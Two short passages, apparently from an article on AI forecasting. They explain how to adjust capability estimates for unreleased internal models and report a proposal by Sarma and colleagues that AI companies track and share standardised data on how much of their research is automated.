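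A forecaster can allow for unreleased models without knowing anything specific about them. If the best internal model is three months ahead of the best public one and the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year, the gap is 3.5 points, or a time horizon about 1.6 times as long. The three-month lead is a guess, and the adjustment applies only to estimates of the best existing model, not the best public one.

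Sarma and colleagues expect outsiders' attempts to infer how much of AI research is automated to be "far less reliable" than monitoring inside the companies. They want the companies to start tracking it now in a standard format, so that the data can be shared if governments or competitors later agree to it. They acknowledge that a single company might refuse to share its figures because they could help competitors or attract regulators. An industry agreement or a government-run exchange would reduce that problem, but the public might still see only a summary.
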